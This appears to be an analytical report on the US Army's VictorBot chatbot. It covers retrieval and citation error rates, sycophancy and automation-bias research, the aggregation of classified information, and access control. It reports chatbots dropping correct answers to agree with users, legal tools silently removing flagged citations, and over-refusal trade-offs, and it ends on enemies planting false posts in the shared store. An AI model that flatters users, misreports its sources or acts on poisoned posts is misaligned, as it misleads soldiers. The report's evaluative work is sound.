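If a soldier asks VictorBot how much power to use when jamming drones in a town, the search might miss the one report that covers this, or find one that is mistaken or out of date. The language model might misstate a good report, for example by giving the power setting for open country. Or the answer might be right but link to a report that never mentions power, so a soldier who checks the report would find no support for the answer.

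Suzgun and Magesh each sorted their wrong answers by cause. The table groups their categories to match the first three failures.

| Cause | News chatbots, 2026 | Legal tools, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the right source | 71.5% | 20–47% |
| The source was out of date or did not apply | 1.8% | 23–38% |
| The model misused what it found | 17.5% | 28–61% |

These percentages are rough. Three AI models sorted the 1,497 news errors, and all three agreed on only 55 percent of them. A legal error could have several causes, so the ranges for the legal tools overlap. Most of the difference between the news and legal figures probably comes from the questions. A news question usually depends on one detail, such as a date, and the main difficulty is finding the article. A legal question often also requires interpretation. VictorBot will get both kinds, since one soldier may ask which battery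 fits a radio and another how to hide a command post.

When a search misses the right source, it usually finds something similar. One of the Hindi news questions was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent, but the chatbots found English sources that gave 10 to 12 percent and answered from those. For a question about a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on the type of court motion involved, although the answer depended on the law of negligence. A soldier who asks VictorBot why a radio link drops every afternoon may need the report about overheated antennas, which might not mention dropped links.

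Westlaw puts a red flag on court decisions that are no longer good law, but in several answers its AI tool repeated a rule from an overruled case and left out the citation. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software wrote the answer first and then removed the flagged citations, which made the least reliable statements the hardest to check. Victor would have the same fault if it hid withdrawn manuals from the list of sources but left them in the search. The software should remove them before the model starts writing.

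A current document can also describe an old rule. Lexis+ AI cited a valid abortion case but relied on that case's description of an earlier decision, which the Supreme Court had since overturned. An Army handbook still in force might quote a procedure from an outdated manual.

The legal tools also misread good sources. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided, and it once presented a company's promise to its customers as the court's ruling. A model could easily make the same kind of mistake with after-action reviews, which record suggestions, disagreements and failed attempts. For example, it might present an idea that a unit tried and rejected as the unit's recommendation.

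### Whether the source supports the sentence

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports written by 14 AI models. Eleven were leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At least 94 percent of their links worked and at least 80 percent led to relevant pages. But the pages supported the cited facts only 39 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48 percent.

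Under the test's strict rules, a fact missing from the page counted against the model as much as one the page contradicted, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. An AI model did the grading, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments to calibrate it.

More searching made the citations worse. As the number of times two models used their tools rose from 2 to 150 per question, the share of cited facts that their sources supported fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models may have confused their sources as they gathered more material. If VictorBot writes short answers from a few passages, it will be closer to the low end of that range, where about one cited fact in five was still unsupported.

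Other tests give different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's research tool to 94 percent for Claude with search. In another, based on questions from real users, the best system reached only 65 percent for citation quality. Because these results vary so much, none of them is a reliable estimate for VictorBot.

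### What newer systems score

The products in the Stanford test are now old, as beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) warns. It also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool, though a single brief can't show how often the tool makes errors.

*VLAIR* (2025), a broader test by the benchmarking company Vals AI, put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had produced them. The products scored 78 to 81 percent for accuracy on the questions they answered. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders, Westlaw and LexisNexis, did not take part, so the scores can't show how much they have improved. Vals AI also let companies withdraw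 their products before publication, which may have made the results look better.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems on 317 questions about European privacy law and a national civil code. Each system paired one of four language models with a search by either exact words or meaning. With GPT-5, the newest of the four models, 8 to 36 percent of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. On 142 further questions from a legal expert, the range was 18 to 34 percent, and the older GPT-4 did better in every setup. Neither search method was consistently better. GPT-5 was a year old when the paper was published, so current models may do better.

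Long answers are risky because each added claim may be unsupported. In the same study, GPT-5 in its best setup on the privacy questions made about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5 percent of its claims were unsupported, but 20 percent of its answers contained at least one. If each claim had the same independent chance of failing, that figure would be 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24 percent. VictorBot could reduce the share of its answers that contain an error by leaving out things the soldier didn't ask about.

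Newer models don't always cite more reliably. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that false citations did not fall steadily across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. It also mentions a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, of which 1,264 date from 2026. Some of that growth must come from lawyers using AI more.

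Mistakes in the question can cause errors too. Suzgun and colleagues put one false detail in each of a set of news questions, for example by crediting a figure to the wrong organization. Four chatbots scored 88 to 96 percent on the ordinary questions but only 19 to 70 percent on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. The legal tools in the Stanford test handled false assumptions better, though only 22 of its questions contained one. A soldier might make this kind of mistake by asking VictorBot which jammer setting stops a drone controlled through an optical fiber, since no jammer setting can stop one.

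Multiple-choice tests make chatbots look more accurate than they are in normal use. When Suzgun's team removed the answer options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87 to about 71 percent. So a score on MilBench, the Army analysts' multiple-choice test, would probably overstate how often VictorBot's written answers are right.

### Working out the error rate

Small failure rates add up when an answer depends on several steps. Suppose VictorBot's search finds the right passage for 90 percent of questions, and the model reports the passage faithfully 95 percent of the time. The share of right answers is then:

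0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%

Out of 1,000 questions, the search would fail on 100. The model would misreport the passage in 45 of the other 900, which makes 145 wrong answers. This assumes that every failed search leads to a wrong answer, though the model would sometimes answer correctly from its training or by guessing.

Someone planning an operation usually asks more than one question. If each answer had an 85.5 percent chance of being right and the errors were independent, the chance that ten answers were all right would be 0.855¹⁰, or about 21 percent.

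VictorBot could avoid some errors by declining to answer when the passages it finds look weak. If it declined 80 of the 100 questions where the search had failed, but also needlessly declined 100 of the 900 where the search had worked, it would answer 800 questions from the right passage and get 760 right and 40 wrong. It would also give wrong answers to the 20 remaining questions where the search had failed, for a total of 60 wrong answers.

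| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 855 | 145 | 0 | 14.5% |
| Decline when passages look weak | 760 | 60 | 180 | 7.3% |
| Decline only on failed searches | 855 | 45 | 100 | 5.0% |

The last row is an ideal, because failed searches are hard to spot when they return something similar to the right passage. The realistic choice is between the first two rows, and it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer earns one point, each refusal earns zero, and each wrong answer loses *c* points, answering everything scores 855 − 145*c* and the cautious policy scores 760 − 60*c*. The cautious policy is therefore better when a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That would usually be true of a jammer setting, but perhaps not of the number of a supply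 form.

A refusal should also be clear. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law and then answered from its training data. This earned it partial credit, but a soldier in a hurry might read only the answer. When VictorBot can't find a source, it would do better to report that and suggest posting the question on Victor's forum instead of answering.

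### A lesson that is true somewhere else

Suzgun's team called some of the chatbots' errors "smart wrong" answers, which matched the source but not the question. Answers drawn from lessons learned are especially prone to this error, because VictorBot could accurately tell a soldier in a wet forest what worked in dry hills.

If one in ten of the faithfully reported passages doesn't fit the soldier's circumstances, the share of right answers falls to 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 77 percent, and the number of wrong answers per 1,000 rises from 145 to about 230. A test that only compared each answer with its source would miss all the additional errors. The Stanford researchers caught such errors by marking a legal answer wrong if its source came from the wrong court or an overruled case. The Army would need a similar test, with questions that state the soldier's equipment, location and date,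 and graders who know how much those details matter.

Lawyers have an advantage in judging which sources to rely on, because courts rank above one another and publishers track which decisions still stand. Even so, three of the four products that Vals AI tested scored much lower on the 14 questions that involved the laws of more than one place, as did the lawyers. The Army ranks its doctrine, but it has no equivalent of a court to overrule a sergeant's forum post, and many reports in Victor may never have been confirmed or disproved.

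### Compared with searching by hand

The Army can fairly reply that soldiers also make mistakes without VictorBot. In the U.S. Army's August 2026 statement, Lt. Col. Jonathan Nielsen described soldiers searching through websites and documents that "may or may not even have the answers they need". Some will give up and guess, or copy whatever their last unit did. A chatbot that is wrong 145 times in 1,000 would be an improvement if those soldiers are wrong more often than that.

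The Vals AI test gives this argument some support. The company also gave its questions to lawyers at a US firm who were experienced in legal research. They had two weeks and could use any tool except generative AI. On a combined score for accuracy, quality of sources and presentation, the lawyers got 69 percent and the AI products got 74 to 78 percent. The AI products' average beat the lawyers' score on three-quarters of the questions. Part of the gap may be because the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which could leave out points the graders were looking for. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products.

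*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) found the opposite. Its participants rated human experts above AI models at finding relevant Indian cases, with higher scores for accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. The models tended to invent cases, which counted against them. The two tests used different models, questions and legal systems, so they don't directly contradict each other.

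Both studies compared people to AI working alone, so they don't show whether a soldier does better with Victor than without it, which is what the Army needs to know. A soldier might catch VictorBot's mistakes, or might accept a wrong answer that a slower search would have exposed.

The Army does not appear to have published any accuracy test of Victor. It could run a useful one with the soldiers already trying the system. Half would answer a set of realistic questions with Victor, and the other half would use the existing websites and call their usual contacts. Specialists would grade the answers without knowing which group wrote them, and record how long each answer took and which errors could have hurt someone.

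## Whether soldiers would trust the answers too much

A wrong answer from VictorBot does harm only if a soldier acts on it. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, gave WIRED one reason to expect that some would. He said chatbots' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with users at the cost of accuracy, could be "particularly worrisome in a context of intelligence analysis", as IBTimes UK quoted him. He was speaking hypothetically. The worry makes sense because analysts often start with a guess about what the enemy is doing and then look for reports that bear on it. If a chatbot picks reports to suit the guess, the analyst becomes more certain without good reason.

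### How a question invites agreement

A captain who already wants to put his command post in an abandoned factory might ask VictorBot which reports show that factories hide a command post well. The search looks for passages that resemble his question, so it favors reports from units that tried this and liked it. The language model may also lean towards the answer his wording suggests he wants. If he had asked what happened to units that used factories, he might have learned about a unit that a drone found by following tire tracks to the door.

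People seldom notice when they word a question in a way that favors one answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes research on search engines in which people typed "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" instead of asking about caffeine's effects. The results matched the wording, and the users didn't correct for it.

Batista and Griffiths also summarize several chatbot experiments from 2025. Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behavior in 58 percent of cases involving medical and mathematical questions. In about 15 percent of cases, the model dropped a right answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. Wang and colleagues told models "I believe the answer is X" when X was wrong. The models agreed 64 percent of the time on average, ranging from 47 to 95 percent across seven model families.

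Companies have since replaced most of those models, so the problem may have shrunk, but researchers do not appear to have published comparable scores for the leading models of late 2026. In February 2026, GPT-5 still accepted most of the false details that researchers planted in news questions.

### More confident but no closer to the truth

The February 2026 paper that IBTimes UK mentioned in its article on Victor is by Batista and Griffiths of Princeton. They argue that a chatbot's sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly logical person who doesn't know how the chatbot chose its evidence.

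Suppose the captain gives his plan for the factory a 50 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound, 80 percent of the reports on file should be favorable, and if it isn't, 40 percent should be. Each favorable report is then twice as likely if the plan is sound, so it doubles the odds. After three of them the odds are 8 to 1, and he is 89 percent sure. But if VictorBot picked those reports because the captain liked the plan, he would have seen three favorable ones whether or not the plan was sound, so he should still be at 50 percent.

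To test the idea, the researchers asked 557 people online to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another set of numbers. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups.

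| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

GPT-5.1 without special instructions had much the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to praise participants but not told which numbers to show, and 11.8 percent of the group found the rule. The choice of numbers therefore seems to have mattered more than flattery.

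The task was abstract, took about five minutes, and had low stakes. GPT-5.1's examples may not have come from a tendency to please users, either. A model given 2, 4, 6 and the guess "goes up by two" might offer 8, 10, 12 just because they continue the pattern, though the captain would be no better off. The random numbers also left most people without the answer, but they made people doubt their guesses, which was justified because most of the guesses were wrong.

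This weakens the Army's argument that citations will keep VictorBot's answers reliable. The captain could open all three reports, find that each is genuine and matches VictorBot's description, and still be misled about how factories turn out.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Unlike sycophancy, which is a fault in the model, *automation bias* is a fault in the user, who follows a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A soldier might use a jammer setting VictorBot recommends even though the manual in the vehicle forbids it, or skip a safety check because VictorBot didn't mention it. An essay from the Modern War Institute, *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, calls this "accept-and-forget thinking" and argues that fast information encourages it.

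Trusting automated systems too much has contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification helped cause two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a chain of human and machine errors, including an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

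Lauren Kahn, whom WIRED interviewed about Victor, ran an experiment with Horowitz on 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

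People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. They did so an estimated 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while more knowledge teaches them its limits. The estimate for people with the most background is based on fewer participants, since three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on the scale of AI background, which runs from 0 to 1. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

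Switching is also a rough measure of bias, because it was sometimes right. In practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing, so those who knew they were guessing had good reason to listen to an adviser.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. This time they counted errors, and only in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice by looking at the aircraft. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent.

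The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77 percent of the practice aircraft right against the civilians' 52 percent. The gap in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for that, but they couldn't adjust for the difference in timing. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become common, so some of the cadets' caution may reflect familiarity with chatbots.

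A more accurate VictorBot could make soldiers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Greater accuracy would usually still be worth having. If VictorBot gave 145 wrong answers in 1,000 and soldiers caught 40 percent of them, they would act on 87. If a better version gave only 50 wrong answers, but soldiers relied on it more and caught just 10 percent, they would act on 45.

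### What officers say, and what one general said

Surveys of American officers suggest that their trust in AI depends on what it is used for. Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room*. He asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology. He varied nine of the technology's features at random, such as its accuracy and the number of civilians it killed, and converted the officers' trust ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

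Officers' average trust in AI was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest. Officers trusted AI more when international rules governed it, though one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Officers trusted AI less for strikes than for intelligence collection, which was among the uses they trusted most, at 0.68. This may be reasonable, since a mistake in a strike can kill people immediately. But it means officers may be less cautious in a field close to the one Scharre worries about.

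Nearly 100 senior officers gave usable responses, according to Lushenko's earlier account in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. He later surveyed almost 500 students training to become officers at American universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. As lieutenants, they would be among VictorBot's natural users. But Lushenko asked about imaginary military technology, and people may be more relaxed about a chatbot that finds old reports.

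In October 2025 Maj. Gen. William "Hank" Taylor, the acting commander of Eighth Army, the US field army in South Korea, spoke to reporters about using a chatbot, saying that "Chat and I are really close lately." DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* reports that he had been working with his soldiers on how individuals make decisions, and was "trying to build models to help all of us". He was interested in how he made personal decisions that affected his organization and its readiness. He also said his command regularly used AI to predict supply and maintenance needs, and he was excited about using it to write weekly intelligence reports and predict events.

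Militarnyi's *Some U.S. Military Personnel, Including Generals, Begin Using Generative Chatbots for Decision-Making*, relaying a Business Insider report, went further and said he was improving how his headquarters made operational decisions. Eighth Army later denied that he used AI tools for any personnel, operational or command decision. Its spokesperson told Blaze Media, in *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*, that he had tried public and Army-approved tools only to learn and explore.

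Taylor's remarks are good evidence that a general was consulting a chatbot about how he makes decisions. They are weak evidence of anything more, since he never claimed that it had told him what to order. Even so, when a commander talks through his own reasoning with a chatbot, it may just agree with the opinions he gives it.

### Ignoring good advice

Soldiers can also make mistakes by rejecting a machine's correct answer. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Scharre, who is concerned about sycophancy, also warns in *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* that "if warfighters don't trust the technology, they won't use it."

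The best military evidence of such distrust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close copy of a real AI system that recommends targets on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong signs of distrust, despite widespread fears of automation bias, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract that the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*.

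The West Point experiment seems to support the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of rounds and civilians in 45 percent, far more often than either group followed bad advice. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in four rounds out of nine, which would produce about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The comparison includes 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI and the cadet already agreed. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

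A more basic reason not to assume that soldiers would ignore VictorBot is that they usually ask it when they don't have an answer, whereas people in the aircraft experiments chose an answer before they saw any advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got them all right. A private who has never set up a jammer is therefore probably more likely to accept a bad answer than a specialist with ten years on the equipment, and is also less able to spot one.

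Distrust can also be sensible. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) warns the Army against both neglecting generative AI and believing inflated claims about it. The paper found that Donovan, an AI system for military staffs, was poor at calculation and at reasoning about geography, so a planner would be right to stop asking it for distances.

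### Sources, confidence labels and training

The Army's main safeguard is to show where each answer came from. In the Israeli experiment, adding explanations to the AI's recommendations made personnel less averse to them, which helps only when the recommendation is good. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that prompt users to check the output themselves work best. VictorBot could do some of this by printing the relevant sentence from a report next to each claim, with its date and place, so that soldiers can see whether it fits without opening a link.

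Quoting sources wouldn't help the captain with the factory, because his sources were all real. To help him, the software would have to reword his question neutrally before searching, then report how many units had succeeded and how many had failed. The Princeton results favor a fair sample like this over a chatbot that always argues back, since random examples led about twice as many people to the rule as deliberately contrary ones did. Reports are harder to sample fairly than numbers, though, because units may be slower to write up their failures than their successes.

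A second option is for VictorBot to state how sure it is. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested the effect of showing people an AI's confidence in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overrated their own judgment, but they also made less effort when the AI was confident. A "high confidence" label could therefore persuade soldiers who overrate their own judgment to take an answer more seriously, but it could also lead soldiers to stop checking. The researchers preferred to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and pass the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. VictorBot can't make soldiers' decisions for them, but it could direct questions to the forum when the evidence for an answer is weak.

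Labels also influence some people more than others. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to the comparable civilians.

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point study suggests training against automation bias could be effective. That hope is reasonable, but the study compared two groups of people and did not test a course. West Point selects its students, and they differ from civilians in many ways besides their lessons on AI. A one-hour briefing might even make soldiers rely on AI more, since in the earlier nine-country study people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than those with almost none. Soldiers might learn more by practicing on questions whose answers the instructor knows, including some that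 VictorBot gets wrong, and finding out immediately whether they were right to believe it.

The Army should be wary of using soldiers' ratings to improve the chatbot. In two of the 2025 experiments that Batista and Griffiths describe, people preferred sycophantic chatbots. In one, they rated the answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. In the other, they considered the sycophantic chatbot less biased. If the contractor fine-tuned VictorBot on soldiers' ratings, it could produce a chatbot that they like but that agrees with them too often. A better test would be to ask each question twice, once in neutral words and once in the words of someone who has already made up his mind, and check whether the advice changes.

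## Secret information and false posts in a shared store

A report that helps other units avoid a weakness could also help an enemy exploit it. If a soldier posts that a jammer fails in a certain kind of valley, other crews can move theirs, but an enemy who reads the post can fly drones up such valleys. While these reports are spread across many databases, a spy has as much trouble finding them as a soldier does. Victor would make them easy to find for anyone who got in, and an intruder who could also write posts might mislead every soldier who asked about a subject by posting false information on it.

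### When harmless reports add up to a secret

The rules on government secrets come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the system, was still applying in August 2026. The order sets three levels of classification, based on the harm a leak could be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Only authorized officials can make the original decision to classify information. They must be able to describe the damage, and the information must fall into a listed category, such as military operations or system vulnerabilities.

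The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that no single item reveals and that itself meets the standard for classification.

Suppose three soldiers post on Victor's forum. A mechanic writes that crews in dusty places should switch off one type of radar for two hours a week to clean its generator, unless they have a spare. A supply sergeant complains that his base has one of these radars and that its spare generator is away for repair until October. An officer at the same base recommends doing all weekly maintenance at 5 a.m. on Sundays, before the heat. Each post is harmless on its own, but anyone who reads all three can work out that the base will have no radar early on Sunday mornings until October.

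VictorBot is built to combine reports, so it could produce this kind of secret by accident. A soldier might ask how that base maintains its radar and get all three facts in one paragraph. No official would have reviewed the combination, because it didn't exist until the model wrote the answer, and checking the posts one at a time would not have caught it.

Software could catch some cases. The Pentagon manual *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) requires officials to record their decisions about combinations in classification guides and to send a machine-readable copy of each guide to a central office. Victor could check its answers against these guides, but it would miss any combination that officials hadn't foreseen. Officials normally have to review a guide only once every five years.

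Under the order, American agencies must protect a foreign government's information at least as well as that government requires. An unclassified Victor might therefore have to leave out something Ukrainian officers shared in confidence, even if an American analyst saw nothing sensitive in it. The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. That should help Victor, since a brigade can't classify the report of a failed exercise just to avoid looking bad.

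### What the Army has said about Victor's security

The U.S. Army statement of August 2026 calls Victor "secure". Neither it nor AFCEA's account of Reese's talk gives the highest classification level Victor can handle, names its network, or says whether soldiers can use their own phones. The plan for phone access suggests an unclassified system, perhaps one that also holds controlled unclassified information, despite the press claim that its data is classified. The Army could also run a second copy on the secret network, as it did with CamoGPT.

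An unclassified Victor would lack some of the most useful lessons. Missile crews back from the Iran campaign, for example, may have put their best reports on the secret network, as captains in Baghdad did with CavNet. If VictorBot finds nothing on a subject, it should tell the soldier that the secret network may have something. Otherwise he might conclude that nobody has solved the problem.

Soldiers' profiles and questions would also be sensitive. Profiles will change when soldiers move to another theater, so a whole battalion's profiles could show where it was going. A sudden run of questions about starting trucks in extreme cold might reveal the destination earlier. The Army would have to guard any log of questions as carefully as the reports.

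The Army's later contract with Kaizen Laboratories for a classified-material platform is separate from the Victor contract, so it is not evidence that Victor holds secrets. The Kaizen contract covers staff workflows, records and reporting, but readers could confuse the two because the amounts are similar. Ceder (2026), in *US Army, Kaizen Laboratories to establish common software platform for classified material*, reported in October that the Army had awarded Kaizen $43 million, close to the $43.9 million maximum of the Victor contract. The article also gives the Kaizen contract's value as $49 million.

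### Filtering the search

The safest way to keep a soldier from seeing a report he isn't allowed to read is to withhold it from the language model when it answers him. Each stored passage carries a label showing who may read it. When the soldier asks a question, the software looks up his role and searches only the passages open to him. This is usually called *role-based access control*. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the research, calls access control the most fundamental defense for such systems.

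The filter works best before the software ranks the passages. If the software picked the best eight first and then removed seven that the soldier wasn't allowed to read, the model would have to answer from one, even if good permitted passages ranked just below those eight. The executive order already requires agencies to mark which portions of a classified document are secret. For the filter to use those markings, the software has to keep them with each paragraph when it splits up the document.

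*Permit* (2026) notes that some systems instead remove sensitive details from the finished answer. This is riskier because the model has already used the forbidden text. The software might delete an enemy frequency but keep advice that makes sense only to someone who knows that frequency.

Links between reports need checking too. If Victor uses a knowledge graph, a report that a soldier is allowed to read could lead the search to a restricted one about the same radio. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks the user's access rights each time the search moves from one item to another. It also warns that such protections commonly make a system less useful, slower or worse at searching.

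Researchers have also tried letting an AI model decide who may see what. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85 percent accuracy on invented roles and a set of documents. At that rate, 150 of every 1,000 decisions would be wrong, either leaking information or refusing it needlessly. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that turn questions into database searches. The models that leaked less tended to refuse too much, and those that answered more freely risked breaking the limits. A fixed rule in ordinary software is more dependable, but it relies on documents being labeled correctly. Many offices wrote the reports that Victor is meant to collect, so some labels will probably be wrong or missing.

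### Why fine-tuning is harder to restrict

A fine-tuned model has no separate passages to filter. Whatever it has absorbed from its training documents, it carries into every conversation. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) therefore proposes a strict rule: an organization may give a fine-tuned model only to people who are allowed to read every document in its training set. For a model with several users, this means

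permitted training documents = (documents user 1 may read) ∩ (documents user 2 may read) ∩ …

where ∩ means the documents that both groups have in common.

Suppose a clerk is allowed to read 10,000 reports. A missile crew chief can read those and 2,000 more on missile defense, and an intelligence analyst can read the clerk's 10,000 and 3,000 others about the enemy. If the Army trained one model for all three, it could use only the 10,000 reports they share. A retrieval system could store all 15,000 and show each person only the reports they are allowed to read. The Army could also fine-tune a separate model for each group, but that would cost more, and it might have to retrain a model whenever the access rules changed.

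*TRAP* (2026) found that models memorized more when the training set was smaller, when training continued after results on held-out examples had stopped improving, and when the data contained rare cases among many easy ones. The last finding is a concern for the Army because a single unusual report may be the most sensitive one in a collection. The paper proposes penalizing memorization during training, which doesn't require anyone to mark the secrets in advance.

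Testing can't easily prove that a model has forgotten something. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) cites evidence that information can still be recovered after a model has largely stopped giving it when asked directly. The safest approach for the company that fine-tunes Victor's models would be to train them on published doctrine and examples of good answers, and leave soldiers' reports in the searchable store.

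### The memo on the Army's command system

The Army had trouble controlling access to another system it was building quickly. Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, connects soldiers, sensors and vehicles with commanders. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril said the prototype was working in a field test eight weeks after it won the contract.

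On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli signed an internal memo about the prototype. Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, a different post from Alex Miller's. Breaking Defense obtained the memo and first reported on it. Pomerleau's article *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quoted Chiulli, who complained that there appeared to be a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

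BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) carries the account by Reuters, which also saw the memo. Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what." Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy might get in and stay there undetected.

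The Army replied that it had dealt with the problems, which Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, took to mean that it had fixed them. But Leonel Garciga, the chief information officer, was quoted as saying only that his office had helped with "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and putting "mitigations in place", and a mitigation can reduce a risk without removing the fault. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform.

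In July 2026 the Army announced that NGC2 was ready for use across the force (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). Officials told reporters that every application now went through code scans and risk assessments before use, and that monitoring tools had recently isolated one that was behaving oddly (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). These steps address Chiulli's complaint about unchecked software. Neither article describes limits on what data each user can see or a log of users' actions, so the public evidence that the Army fixed those faults is mostly Garciga's general statement.

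The memo is about NGC2, which has a different contractor, so it is not evidence of faults in Victor. But Victor's development has also moved quickly, and it will need the access rules and logs that NGC2 lacked. Its designers will also have to make signing in easy. Axios reported that an early version of NGC2's tablet software made soldiers in moving vehicles repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves, until commanders pushed the companies to change it.

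### Mistaken and hostile posts

Most bad posts on Victor will probably be honest mistakes. A sergeant might misremember a part number or praise a fix that seemed to work only because the weather had cooled. An enemy who got hold of a soldier's account could write a false post that looked like one of these mistakes.

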